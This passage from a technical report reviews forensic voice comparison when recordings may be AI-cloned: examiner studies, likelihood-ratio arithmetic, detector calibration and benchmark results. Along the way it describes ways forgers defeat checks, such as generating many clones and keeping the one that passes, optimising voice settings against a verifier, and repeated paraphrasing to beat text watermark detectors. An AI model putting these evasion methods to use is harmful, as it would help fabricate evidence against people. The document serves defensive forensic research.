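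Sadasivan and colleagues used selection similarly against a watermark detector, which looks for a hidden pattern in AI-written text. They had software paraphrase each passage five times in succession and kept the version the detector scored as least suspicious. With the false alarm rate set at 1%, the detector caught fewer than 10% of the passages in every setting they tried. A single published score can therefore fail long before detection in general becomes impossible.

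Chakraborty and colleagues' reply works for a bot with hundreds of posts, but courts often have only one short clip. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) shows that a single sample can be too little even if AI stops improving. Some students naturally write like a language model, so any detector given only one text must either falsely flag some of them or miss some AI-written work. The paper suggests building a profile of each student from several submissions. Examiners in speaker comparison already do this with reference recordings, which show what is normal for one person instead of for everyone.

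Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, argue that noise, compression and better synthesis make the distributions of real and fake speech overlap, which "guarantees a non-zero error floor for any detector". This is correct for recordings of a fixed length and quality if the distributions do overlap, but it doesn't show how high the floor is. A floor of one in a million would hardly matter, while one of 30% would make the test almost worthless. They did not estimate the floor. Their experiments measured the errors of one existing detector, which were higher for newer synthesis software and may be far above the minimum.

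Their other argument, which doesn't depend on convergence, is that a detector learns from examples and may fail under conditions its training data did not cover. They list eight factors that vary, including microphones, compression formats, accents and synthesis tools. If each had ten settings, there would be 100 million combinations, and one new compression format would add 10 million more. They call the growing gap between these combinations and the available data "coverage debt". A forger can look for the combination where the detector is weakest, so its average performance is a poor measure of its security.

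The multiplication exaggerates the problem if a detector can apply what it learns under one set of conditions to others. Berisha and colleagues reply that the traces of synthesis are too inconsistent for that. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) likewise describes unfamiliar generation methods as a fundamental problem. Poor generalization is a more immediate reason to distrust detectors than the TV bound, because it can make a detector miss a forgery that a better test would have caught.

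The tester can sometimes know something that the forger doesn't. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) explains that a developer can use a secret key to put a hidden statistical pattern, or watermark, into a model's output. This deliberately makes the output's distribution differ from that of genuine samples, so the test can keep working however realistic the output becomes. But it requires the developer's cooperation, and a forger can choose software without a watermark.

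Another option is to keep part of the test secret. *SPRINT* (2025) does this for a system that identifies which model generated an image. A forger can build practice versions with guessed keys, but can't tune an image against the real test without the right key. The design assumes that the forger can't keep submitting images and learning from the results. Even a secret test can't find a difference where none exists, whereas a watermark creates one. A secret test would also be awkward to use in court, because the other side needs to examine the method to challenge it.

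The advantage can also be physical. *Keyless Authentication and Authenticated Capacity* (Tu and Lai, 2021) describes a system without a key. The noisy channel from the real sender has effects that an opponent can't easily reproduce over a different channel, and the receiver relies on those effects to authenticate messages.

An examiner in a criminal case rarely has a key or a special channel, but may have reference recordings that the forger never obtained. In Mor's model, these help only if the questioned sample contains more material than the forger had to copy from. Darien had a recording of Eiswert and controlled the length of the clip. If he had held at least as much speech as he needed to produce, the model's limit for any test would be 50%, even if the police had recorded the principal for a year. A signed recording would avoid this problem, because a forger can't learn the signing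 key by collecting samples of the voice.

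## What speaker comparison reports when the voice is cloned

The mathematical limits on detecting forgeries apply to the best possible test. Ordinary speaker comparison was designed to separate one person's natural voice from another's, not to detect forgeries, so only experiments can show what it will report about a clone. Most of these experiments have tested software or untrained listeners. Malinka and colleagues also tested practising forensic examiners. Only three people in the Czech Republic routinely did this work at the time, and two of them took part.

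### Two examiners listen for synthetic speech

Malinka and colleagues used the public speech of nine English-speaking and four Czech public figures. For each person, they prepared five recordings of four sentences each. One was genuine, two were full clones, and two were genuine except for one sentence, which they replaced with a synthetic version. They made one full clone and one partly synthetic recording with YourTTS, an open-source program from 2022, and the other two with the commercial service ElevenLabs, which they used in 2024. Each program had about three minutes of the person's speech to copy.

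The examiners first listened without tools or reference recordings and judged whether each sentence was genuine or synthetic. In the full clones, they detected 94% of the YourTTS sentences in English and 84% in Czech, but only 65% and 63% of the ElevenLabs sentences. They do their casework in Czech, so difficulty with English cannot fully explain the lower rates for ElevenLabs.

The Czech averages conceal opposite patterns of error:

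| Czech sentences | Examiner A correct | Examiner B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine recordings | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| YourTTS full clones | 13 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| ElevenLabs full clones | 4 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

Each examiner's usual verdict was weak evidence. Examiner A called every genuine sentence genuine, but also 12 of the 16 ElevenLabs sentences, so that verdict had a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 for a genuine sentence against an ElevenLabs one. Examiner B called every ElevenLabs sentence synthetic, but also 11 genuine ones. B's verdict of "synthetic" therefore had a ratio of about 1.5 for an ElevenLabs sentence against a genuine one.

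Both examiners knew they were unsure. They made 46 errors on the Czech recordings, none with high certainty and only two with medium certainty. They might have made far fewer errors if they could have declined to answer, as the spectrogram examiners did when "no opinion" was an option.

Training gave the experts no consistent advantage over the public. On the same English recordings, they were better than 82 non-experts at detecting full ElevenLabs clones, scoring 0.79 against 0.48 on a measure that combines fakes caught with false alarms. They did worse on recordings that contained a single YourTTS sentence, scoring 0.68 against 0.90.

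### The likelihood ratios for the clones

Examiner A then analysed the 20 Czech recordings much as in a real case, without access to the earlier answers. The examiner compared each one with a separate genuine recording of the same public figure by listening to both, measuring pitch where possible and obtaining a likelihood ratio from speaker recognition software. The examiner knew that some recordings were synthetic and was told to consider that possibility, which routine casework does not require. Malinka and colleagues counted any conclusion that leaned towards synthesis, even a hedged one, as a flag.

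| Recordings | Likelihood ratios | Flagged as possibly synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.1 to 388 | 0 of 4 |
| YourTTS full clones | 0.00000009 to 0.97 | 4 of 4 |
| ElevenLabs full clones | 32.7, 14.9, 4.6 and 0.002 | 2 of 4 |
| One YourTTS sentence | 215 in one case | 4 of 4 |
| One ElevenLabs sentence | 6.6 to 85.7 | 1 of 4 |

The software gave every full YourTTS clone a ratio below 1, which is evidence that the voice is not the known speaker's. Three of the four ElevenLabs clones had ratios within the range for genuine recordings. The examiner flagged the one at 4.6 but not those at 32.7 and 14.9. On the island with 101 inhabitants, a ratio of 32.7 would raise the probability that the defendant was the speaker from about 1% to 25%.

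The clone with the highest likelihood ratio had an average pitch of about 114 hertz, compared with 88 in the reference recording. The ratio did not reflect this difference, which was a warning sign but not proof of cloning, since people also raise their pitch when they speak loudly or with excitement.

Malinka and colleagues did not calculate Cllr, the average penalty for misleading ratios, but their four results for full ElevenLabs clones are enough to work out its different-speaker half. The penalty for each clone is log₂(1 + LR), and the average is

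(5.07 + 3.99 + 2.49 + 0.00) / 4 ≈ 2.9.

A system that always reported a likelihood ratio of 1 would score 1. Leaving out any one of the four clones gives an average between 2.2 and 3.9, so the poor result does not depend on a single recording. Four clones are still far too few to predict how the software would perform on others. For the four full YourTTS clones, the same half of Cllr is at most 0.73.

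Adding clones to the calibration data would reduce the penalty but would also pull the ratios for genuine recordings towards 1. All four genuine recordings and three of the four ElevenLabs clones had ratios of 3.1 or more, so a result in that range is about 1.3 times as common for the real speaker as for an ElevenLabs clone. This is a very rough estimate of LR*F*, the ratio for the speaker against a clone, and it is much lower than most of the ratios the software reported.

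### One synthetic sentence in a genuine recording

The examiner did worst with the recordings in which ElevenLabs had generated one sentence, flagging only one of the four. The software calculates a single ratio for the whole recording, so three genuine sentences can outweigh a synthetic one. The high ratio is partly right, because the known person spoke most of the recording, but the disputed sentence could be the one that contains a threat or a confession.

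Careful listening sometimes made up for this. The examiner flagged the YourTTS recording with a ratio of 215 because it had an artefact between 13 and 17 seconds. A separate ratio for the suspicious passage would be more relevant than one for the whole recording, but a single sentence provides little speech to compare. Even with natural voices, the open-code system E3FS3 did much worse with 5 seconds of speech than with 30.

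Malinka and colleagues claim that these failures can happen, not that they are common. They had one examiner's analysis of recordings from four speakers, chosen because enough of their speech was public, and they did not inspect the software's calibration. Because the examiner was warned about synthetic speech, the study also can't show how an examiner would do without a warning, though the warning seems unlikely to have made detection worse. They recommend reporting the speaker comparison separately from any conclusion about whether the speech is synthetic.

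### A system that rejected most clones

In *Can Spoofed Voices Compromise an ASR system?*, Roegner, Werner and Braun report a 2026 result that looks much better for the software. They recorded one German man on three consecutive days and used one or two of the six recordings to clone his voice with ElevenLabs and with Zonos, an open-source model. They made 30 clones with each program and compared them with the four remaining recordings, using the forensic program Phonexia Voice Inspector. The software rejected the clone in 81% of 300 comparisons.

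That average depends on how many comparisons of each type they ran. They compared a clone either with one genuine recording at a time or with all four pooled as the reference.

| Reference | ElevenLabs clones rejected | Zonos clones rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One genuine recording | 100% | 90% |
| Four genuine recordings pooled | 50% | 0% |

The software rejected 95% of clones in the 240 single-recording comparisons and 25% in the 60 pooled ones, so the overall figure of 81% mostly reflects the easier task. If the two types had equal weight, the average would be 60%. The software accepted all the genuine recordings in both types, but there were only ten such comparisons.

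More reference speech probably helps the forger because pooling averages out how the man happened to sound on a particular day and leaves his usual voice, which the cloning software is also designed to reproduce. Extra references helped the authenticator in Mor and colleagues' model, but that authenticator used the best test against a forger, whereas Phonexia's program tested for a different natural speaker. Since examiners usually want as much reference speech as they can get, the pooled result is the more worrying one for casework.

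Two clones made from the same material could also get opposite results, so a forger can improve the odds by making several. If each clone independently had a 10% chance of acceptance, as Zonos clones did against a single recording, at least one of ten would pass about 65% of the time. The forger would need similar software, or luck, to choose one that passes.

The strength of the software's false matches also varied. When Zonos clones passed against a single recording, the likelihood ratios were closer to 1 than when the software correctly rejected them. But in the pooled comparisons, where all the Zonos clones passed, their ratios were stronger on average than those of the ElevenLabs clones. An examiner therefore can't assume that a false match will have a weak likelihood ratio.

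Roegner and colleagues rightly draw no general conclusion from one speaker. They expect clones to appear regularly in casework, citing a 2024 paper by Kudera, Braun and others on cloning and mismatched recordings in forensic speaker recognition. They recommend checking that a recording is authentic before running the software.

### Where clones score like the speaker

Gerlach, Sagasti and Alexander, in the 2026 IAFPA abstracts, cloned seven speakers of British English with Qwen3-TTS, an open-source model that anyone can run offline. They made each clone from a single recording and had it speak the same words as the genuine recordings. For the one speaker whose results they plot, the VOCALISE scores for clones largely overlapped with those for genuine recordings, and so did the main resonances of the vocal tract. All three researchers work for the company that makes VOCALISE and a deepfake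 detector, so they have a commercial reason to recommend detection, although they are also reporting a weakness in their own product.

Voice login systems have the same problem. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes a system that wrongly accepted only 0.01% of real impostors but accepted a high proportion of clones made with three programs. The clones' average similarity score exceeded 0.55, while genuine pairs typically scored between 0.6 and 0.8. In likelihood ratio terms, the 0.01% error rate applies only to *D*, another person's natural voice, and can't be used to judge *F*, a clone of the known speaker.

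A forger can also optimize for the similarity score directly. *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026) starts with a speech model's preset voices and adjusts the voice settings until the output resembles a target speaker. With the threshold set at a 5% false-accept rate, a speaker verifier accepted 2.7% of the preset voices and 89.1% of the adjusted ones. The speech model itself did not change, so the increase came entirely from adjusting the settings. The paper tested only one speech model and notes that a test for synthetic speech might still catch these voices.

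Univaso and San Segundo, in *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios*, tested a program used by forensic laboratories of Argentina's Supreme Court and National Gendarmerie. Its equal error rate rose from 6% for pairs of genuine recordings to 20% when one of the two was a clone, although the test had only 12 speakers. The increase is hard to interpret without knowing whether the test counted a clone and its target as the same speaker. If it did, a higher error rate means that the clones were harder to link to the people they imitated, which would protect someone falsely accused. If it counted them as different speakers, the clones were harder to tell apart from those people, which would put someone falsely accused at greater risk.

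### Clones that point to the wrong person

Speaker comparison software helps a voice actor prove that someone has copied their voice if it links the clone to them. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, 2026) tested this with recordings of 1,168 Japanese voice actors. For each clone, the software searched about 1,100 of the actors for the most similar voice and checked whether the similarity passed a threshold. Kato compared a general speaker recognition network, trained mostly on English speech, with one trained on Japanese voice actors.

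| Cloning program | Network | Clones linked to the right actor | Clones that named an innocent actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-VC | General | 68% | 19% |
| Seed-VC | Voice-actor | 82% | 1.5% |
| Irodori-TTS | General | 51% | 18% |
| Irodori-TTS | Voice-actor | 68% | 4.7% |

A clone counts as a correct link if its similarity to the right actor passes the threshold, and as a wrong accusation if another actor is the closest match and also passes the threshold. A stricter threshold reduced wrong accusations but missed more correct links. For Seed-VC clones on the general network, wrong accusations fell from 19% to 0.3%, and correct links fell from 68% to 14%.

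Kato then cloned the voices of 65 freelance actors who were not in the database, so every match was false. The general network matched about half the clones to someone in the database. The freelancers' real recordings produced false matches almost as often, at 49%, so cloning was not the cause. Trained voices resemble one another, each actor uses many styles, and a search through 1,100 people creates many chances for a coincidental match. Even among 60 voices that a program generated from written descriptions, 17% matched a real actor on the general network and 12% on the specialised one.

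The risk of a coincidental match is smaller when a court already has a named defendant than in a search of this size. But if police find a suspect by searching a database, the recording could be a clone of someone else whose voice resembles the suspect's. The three propositions *S*, *D* and *F* leave out this possibility, because *F* assumes the forger copied the known person.

### What ordinary listeners hear

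The two figures already quoted, 80% for accepting a clone as the same person and 60% for recognising AI speech, come from separate groups of about 300 people each in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). The first group heard two clips and judged only whether the speaker was the same, without knowing that any voice might be artificial. The second heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real.

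Barrington and colleagues made the clones with ElevenLabs from two short recordings per speaker. In the first group, the median listener answered "same person" for all pairs of genuine recordings from one speaker, 83% of pairs in which one recording was a clone, and 11% of pairs from two different people. If we treat these medians as rates, the answer "same person" has a likelihood ratio of about 9 for the real speaker against another person, but only 1.2 for the real speaker against a clone. The first ratio would probably be higher for strangers picked at random, because the researchers paired each speaker with the most similar other voice in their collection.

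The second group correctly labeled 61% of the AI clips and 67% of the real ones, so they answered "AI" about 1.9 times as often for AI speech as for real speech. That answer is weak evidence, but it is more useful against a clone than the judgment of resemblance. Longer clips made listeners more likely to accept a clone as the same person, but also helped people tell real speech from AI.

Lo's preliminary eye-tracking results in the IAFPA abstracts suggest that listeners at first process genuine and converted speech in the same way. Twenty people learned four voices, each paired with a picture of an alien, and then heard genuine and converted sentences. For the first few seconds, they looked at the matching alien in much the same way for both. When they noticed a conversion, their gaze began to diverge about 0.8 seconds into the sentence.

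### Why the results differ

Better cloning software explains part of the variation. The share of clones that Kato's voice-actor network linked to the right person rose from 3% to 64% across versions 1 to 4 of one program, GPT-SoVITS. But newer clones don't always score higher. The ElevenLabs clones that Roegner and colleagues made in 2026 all failed against single recordings, while three of the four that Malinka and colleagues made in 2024 received ratios above 1. The cause of this difference can't be determined, because the two studies used different languages and speakers, and Malinka and colleagues do not name their recognition software.

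Kato's measurements also suggest why small changes in the comparison can matter so much. A clone's closest neighbour among the other clones was a copy of the same person at least 96% of the time, so the clones clearly preserved information about their targets. Yet they sat in a slightly different region from real speech, and a simple classifier could tell the two apart with 73% to 86% accuracy, depending on the network. A threshold set on natural voices can fall between the two regions, leaving many clones so close to it that a change of reference recordings or scoring method can decide whether they pass. An examiner who wants to know LR*F* in a particular case therefore needs clones of the known speaker, compared in the same way as the questioned recording, and can't rely on a rejection rate from another experiment.

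The result also depends on the kind of cloning. In a study in the IAFPA abstracts, Gibb-Reid, Wormald and Hughes cloned the voices of 16 speakers with four accents of English, using both text-to-speech and voice conversion. The voice-conversion clones largely kept the pronunciation of the Yorkshire man whose speech was used as input. For example, speakers of standard southern British English normally use different vowels in "trap" and "bath", but their converted clones used the same vowel in both, as people in Yorkshire do. A forger can avoid much of this by using input speech from someone who already sounds like the target. In an experiment by McVean, 212 listeners were more likely to hear a comparison voice as the reference speaker's when the accents matched. Similar voice quality also made this more likely, even when the accents differed.

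The text-to-speech clones came closer to the targets overall but drifted towards standard British or American pronunciation. Clones of the Yorkshire speakers, for example, used different vowels in "trap" and "bath", which the speakers themselves don't normally do. A careful phonetician might notice this even if the software had accepted the clone. A clone of someone who already speaks standard southern English would contain fewer such clues.

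## Testing separately whether a recording is synthetic

A vowel that the known speaker never uses can suggest that software produced a recording, even when the voice as a whole sounds like the speaker's. An origin test looks for such evidence to assess only whether the speech is human or synthetic. An examiner can do this by ear, by measuring speech sounds, or with software called a detector.

### A likelihood ratio for origin

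If *x* is the result of the test, its likelihood ratio is

LR*O* = *p*(*x* | human speech) / *p*(*x* | synthetic speech).

A test for synthetic speech can't help to distinguish the known speaker (*S*) from another person speaking naturally (*D*), because both are human, so its result leaves LR*D* unchanged. But the result multiplies LR*F*, the ratio for the speaker against a clone, by its own likelihood ratio if the test responds the same way to all human voices and its result is independent of the similarity score. Wang and colleagues rely on the first assumption in their 2024 work on voice login systems.

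In the earlier example, a similarity score of 4 gave an LR*D* of 2,981 and an LR*F* of 1.65. An origin ratio of 20 would raise LR*F* to 33. The table shows the combined ratio for two values of *q*, forgery's share of the alternatives.

| Origin ratio | Combined ratio if *q* is 1% | Combined ratio if *q* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (favours human speech) | about 1,570 | 300 |
| 1 (neutral) | 156 | 16 |
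| 1/20 (favours synthetic speech) | 8.2 | 0.82 |

When *q* is 10%, a moderately good origin test raises the combined ratio from 16 to 300, which no improvement in speaker comparison could do.

A detector may not treat all human voices alike. *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors* (2026) points out that the synthetic speech in a widely used training collection, ASVspoof 2019, came from systems trained on the same people who supplied the real speech. A detector might therefore learn about those voices as well as about synthesis, though nobody yet knows how much this matters. An examiner can guard against this possibility by running the detector on other genuine recordings of the known person.

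### Vowels that separate real speech from clones

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features*, tested whether the measurements used in speaker comparison can also reveal cloned speech. They used recordings of three women and three men, four from YouTube interviews and two from collections of clean read speech. They then generated more than 250 sentences in each person's voice with two commercial services, ElevenLabs and Parrot AI. For each person, they fitted one statistical model to the real speech and another to the cloned speech. They divided the probability of each new measurement under the first model by its probability under the second.

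For some of the measurements, the researchers located each vowel in the recording and measured its formants, the resonances of the vocal tract, at the vowel's midpoint. Others were global, taken regardless of which sound the person was making. The table gives the range across the six people.

| Measurement | Cllr, real against cloned | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Formants of the best vowel, [ʊ] as in "foot" | 0.21–0.44 | 4.4–15.1% |
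| Formants of the second-best vowel | 0.40–0.76 | 10.5–27.8% |
| Formants over all vowels together | 0.66–0.94 | 21.1–37.6% |
| Spectral shape of short slices | 0.76–0.92 | 27.5–36.7% |
| Pitch over the whole recording | 0.86–0.97 | 31.4–42.1% |

The global measurements that examiners and automatic systems use to tell people apart were nearly useless for detecting clones of some speakers. This makes sense, because a good clone reproduces a voice's overall character. Individual vowels depend more on accent and personal habit. The same vowel gave the best results for all six speakers, which probably wasn't due to chance, but Yang and colleagues could only speculate about the reason.

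They also compared real recordings of each person from two sessions, usually more than three years apart. For the "foot" vowel, Cllr between the sessions was 0.51 to 0.71. The first session was thus easier to tell apart from its clones than from the second session, which they take as a sign that the software misses phonetic detail. That inference is reasonable, but the two real sessions were also fairly easy to tell apart. An examiner who models the real voice from one session could therefore mistake the passage of time, or a new microphone, for synthesis, so the model should cover several sessions.

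The method also needs a lot of speech. Yang and colleagues suggest about ten minutes of questioned speech, enough for several hundred usable vowels, and a similar amount of verified speech, but the calls in forensic_eval_01 last 46 seconds. The researchers say their system isn't ready for court. Its error rates apply to clones made with software the examiner has already modelled.

They still prefer such measurements to neural detectors, which they think should not serve as primary evidence in court. An expert can explain a misplaced vowel to a jury, while a neural detector may rely on something irrelevant. They cite a study in which a simple classifier correctly classified over 98% of recordings because the manipulated ones began with a short silence. Other studies they cite found that error rates varied with the speaker's language, accent, age and sex.

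In Britain, police and phoneticians are trying to turn such observations into a method for casework. The University of York's project page, *Deepfakes as forensic evidence*, calls cloning "an increasingly plausible defence" and notes that analysts have no established way to examine it. In *Forensic phonetic methods in authentic and synthetic sample comparison*, Wormald, Gibb-Reid and Hughes restate the question as whether a known speaker produced the recording or it is a deepfake, the same two propositions that LR*F* compares. They plan to convert each of their 16 speakers' voices into each of the others, which would show how much of the input speaker's accent survives.

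A joint project between York and London's Metropolitan Police uses a larger set of real and cloned recordings made by the police. *Developing a forensic methodology for deepfake audio detection*, by Bartle, Boyle and colleagues, describes one strand that compares vowels, consonants, voice quality, hesitations and breathing with a reference recording, and another that examines the signal itself, including how smooth it is and how much it varies over time. The researchers will test both on recordings the analysts have not encountered, then combine them with the automatic detectors that the police are testing. The list of things to examine is sensible, but the project will have no error rates until those tests are done.

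### Detectors and their calibration

Most detectors are neural networks trained on human and synthetic speech from many speakers. A person-specific detector compares the questioned recording with genuine recordings of the person supposedly speaking. *Phoneme-Level Analysis for Person-of-Interest Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) makes this comparison one speech sound at a time. A person-specific detector may not need examples from a new cloning program, because the real person's voice stays much the same when the program appears.

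In *Calibrating POI-based Synthetic Speech Detection*, Le Roux, Cuccovillo and Aichroth (2025) combine several person-specific measurements and adjust the scores using only statistics of the recordings themselves. They report strong results across several datasets and types of cloning software. Automatic adjustment is convenient but doesn't replace calibration on recordings of known origin that resemble those in the case.

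Calibration is not difficult when suitable recordings exist. *Calibrating neural networks for synthetic speech detection* (2024) converts a trained network's scores into likelihood ratios using a little extra data and no retraining. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) uses a separate detector for each type of synthesis fault and calibrates each detector's scores before combining them, so an examiner can report which fault contributed to the result.

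Developers have often neglected this step, as the latest ASVspoof competition showed. ASVspoof, a series of public tests of detectors, began in 2015. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 53 teams. The recordings came from almost 2,000 people who read audiobooks on their own equipment. The main test contained 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 synthetic ones, made with 16 methods absent from the training data.

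In the part of the competition that let teams use large pretrained speech models, the system that best separated real from synthetic speech was badly calibrated. Its scores ranged from 0 to 1 and were apparently probabilities that the speech was human, but the organisers' decision rule was designed for log likelihood ratios. If the prior odds are even, a probability of 0.01 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1/99. Read as a natural log likelihood ratio, 0.01 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.01, which very slightly favours human speech. The organisers' threshold was −0.64, below every score the system could give, so it would have accepted every fake.

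The repair is to replace the score *y* with log(*y*/(1 − *y*)). Wang and colleagues found that this greatly improved the system's decisions. Another team had calibrated its system with logistic regression and achieved a Cllr of 0.2. A court that received only the two systems' rankings would have preferred the first system, even though it could not have used that system's uncorrected scores.

### How detectors fare on unfamiliar speech

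A Cllr of 0.2 applies only to recordings like those in the competition. After the competition, the organisers asked leading teams to run their systems on other collections, and four agreed. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a plain verdict of "synthetic" or "human", calculated from the equal error rate as (1 − error) / error.

| Collection | Equal error rates of the four systems | Likelihood ratio of a verdict |
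|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3–4.3% | 22–29 |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4–12.3% | 7–9 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3–26.6% | 3–5 |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone and internet calls | 13.1–25.6% | 3–7 |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed audio | 10.6–14.9% | 6–8 |
| Public figures' speech from the internet | 6.9–14.7% | 6–14 |

New cloning software can't explain this, because most of these collections are older than ASVspoof 5. Wang and colleagues conclude that detectors learn the peculiarities of particular datasets. Training on more collections helped only somewhat. When the organisers trained their own detector on ASVspoof 5 data, its error rate over 14 pooled test collections was 15.2%. Adding the 2015 training data reduced it to 12.7%, but adding the 2019 data as well raised it to 14.1%.

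The clones that are difficult for people also differ from those that are difficult for detectors. The Czech examiners usually recognised clones made by YourTTS, but of the 16 methods it was the hardest for detectors built on pretrained models. An old program that joins snippets of recorded speech was the hardest for detectors limited to the competition's own training data, but among the easiest for the others.

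Other recent results are also poor:

- *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites a test on deepfakes that circulated in 2024, in which the audio detectors' AUROC fell by about 50% from earlier benchmarks. A fall of that size would take an almost perfect detector close to guessing.
- *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports that nine of 11 freely downloadable detectors were right on only 48% to 63% of clips in a balanced test. One of the 11 labelled every clip fake. The paper promotes a commercial detector, so it has an interest in the free ones looking bad, but its explanation is plausible: most of them learned from synthesis systems built in 2018 or earlier.
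- Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, mixed real or fake speech with real or fake background sounds. Detectors caught fake backgrounds more often than fake speech, mainly because the fake speech came from an unfamiliar source.

Detection also depends on the recording channel. The detector in *SENTRY* (2026) had an equal error rate of 1.25% on full-bandwidth audio and 5.05% through a simulated telephone line, which removes everything above 4,000 hertz. The two tests used different speakers and synthesis programs, so the telephone line may account for only part of the difference. There has been some progress, as teams in the *AT-ADD* (2026) competition clearly beat its baseline systems, but unseen generators and realistic changes in conditions remained a problem there too.

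### Genuine speech that software has cleaned up

People increasingly use AI programs to remove noise and echo from real recordings. These programs often rebuild the sound with the same techniques as voice-cloning software, and so leave similar traces. A detector may therefore label a recording synthetic even though the person did say the words.

In *What Counts as Real?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with two kinds of harmless processing. One restored degraded speech, and the other changed the quality of the voice, for example by making it breathy or creaky, without changing the speaker or the words. They trained a leading detector to sort recordings into four classes by whether the speech was human or synthetic and whether the voice-quality software had processed it. In one run on ASVspoof 5 recordings, with 2,000 in each class, the detector almost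 never confused processed with unprocessed speech, but it was much worse at telling human from synthetic speech once the speech was processed.

| Recordings | Human speech called synthetic | Synthetic speech called synthetic | Likelihood ratio for synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 106 of 2,000 | 1,962 of 2,000 | about 19 |
| Processed | 683 of 2,000 | 1,771 of 2,000 | about 2.6 |

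So processing removed most of the value of a "synthetic" verdict. Training a detector on one kind of processing didn't prepare it for another. A detector trained on voice-quality changes recognised only about 12% of restored human speech as human. After training on restored speech as well, it recognised 88%.

Sagasti, Kelly and Alexander describe the same problem in the IAFPA abstracts. They ran 24 real recordings of three people through a commercial program that removes echo. In a plot of measurements that detectors commonly use, the cleaned recordings lay between the originals and voice clones of the same people, in what they call a "zone of ambiguity". Although all three work for a company that sells a detector, they also report seeing both commercial and open-source detectors make mistakes on such recordings.

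Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues recommend reporting the source of the speech, any processing and the location of any edit as separate findings. If someone has cleaned up the questioned recording, an examiner reporting to a court should also change the human-speech proposition, so that the comparison is between human speech cleaned with similar software and synthetic speech treated the same way. An examiner who compares the recording with untouched human speech will partly be measuring the clean-up.

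### One joint score or two ratios

A bank's telephone line has to let a caller in or refuse, so its designers want a single score that covers identity and origin. Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*, set out the best rule for that decision. In this report's notation, the system should accept the caller if

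(1 − *q*) *cD* / LR*D* + *q* *cF* / LR*F* < prior odds that the caller is the right person.

Here *cD* is the cost of accepting another person and *cF* the cost of accepting a clone, both relative to the cost of refusing the right caller. When both costs are 1, the left side is the inverse of the combined ratio given earlier.

Kurnaz and colleagues trained their speaker and origin tests together to make good decisions of this kind. On ASVspoof 5 data, their best system had an equal error rate of 7.6% in telling the right speaker from synthetic speech. They kept the two tests separate within the system because one that goes straight from sound to a single score doesn't show whether an error came from judging the speaker or the origin.

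A joint score is even less suitable for a court. Suppose recording A is a weak match but almost certainly human, with an LR*D* of 10 and an LR*F* of a million. Recording B is an excellent match, but its origin is doubtful, with an LR*D* of a million and an LR*F* of 1.11.

| *q* | Combined ratio, recording A | Combined ratio, recording B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 111 |
| 10% | 11 | 11 |
| 50% | 20 | 2.2 |

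An examiner who fixed *q* at 10% would report 11 for both. But police investigating A should look for other people with similar voices, while for B they should look for someone who had the software and a motive. If evidence of a forger later raised *q* to 50%, the court could not update the 11 without knowing the two ratios it was calculated from.

Separate reporting can also mislead. A juror who reads that the voice evidence has a ratio of 2,981 and the origin test a ratio of 20 may multiply them and get nearly 60,000. The correct combined ratio can't exceed 2,981 in this example, because the origin test doesn't help rule out another human speaker. The origin ratio alone also omits the similarity score's evidence about cloning. If the forger kept the best of 100 clones, a similarity score of 6 favours the clone by about 7 to 1, so combining it with an origin ratio of 20 gives an LR*F* of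 only about 3.

The separate reporting that Malinka and colleagues recommend is still the better choice for a court, but the report should also explain that the two ratios can't be multiplied together. Where the data allow, the examiner should give LR*F* itself, based on both the similarity score and the origin result.

### Three uses of synthetic speech in validation

How much these ratios can be trusted depends on the recordings used to validate them. Researchers take three approaches to synthetic speech in validation. The oldest is to leave it out, as forensic_eval_01 does, so the results give no information about cloned voices.

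ASVspoof 5 includes synthetic speech as an attack that systems should reject. Seven of its 16 attack methods were adversarial, meaning that the organisers' collaborators had altered the synthetic speech to mislead a detector, a speaker recognition system or both. These alterations made detection substantially harder for systems limited to the competition's training data. Systems with pretrained models performed much better, though adversarial speech generally remained harder for them to detect than ordinary synthetic speech. The organisers fixed the attacks in advance, so the test did not measure performance against a forger who adapts to a particular system.

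The third use of synthetic speech is to replace real recordings that are hard to collect. Milne, Driscoll and Lawrie-Munro of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, also in the IAFPA abstracts, wanted to study how speaker comparison becomes less accurate when two recordings differ in channel or language. They used XTTS, an open text-to-speech model, to make a synthetic counterpart of each recording from 426 speakers, with the same words and a matching channel. They adapted and calibrated the comparison system on 358 of the speakers and tested it on the other 68.

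In English, real and synthetic speech both scored highest when the two recordings being compared came from a microphone, followed by telephone, hidden listening device and mobile phone. The order in French was similar. Scores for both kinds of speech also fell when one recording was in English and the other in French. But synthetic scores were lower overall and varied less. For individual speakers, the correlation between real and synthetic scores was typically 0.40 to 0.75 in English and had a median of about 0.48 in French.

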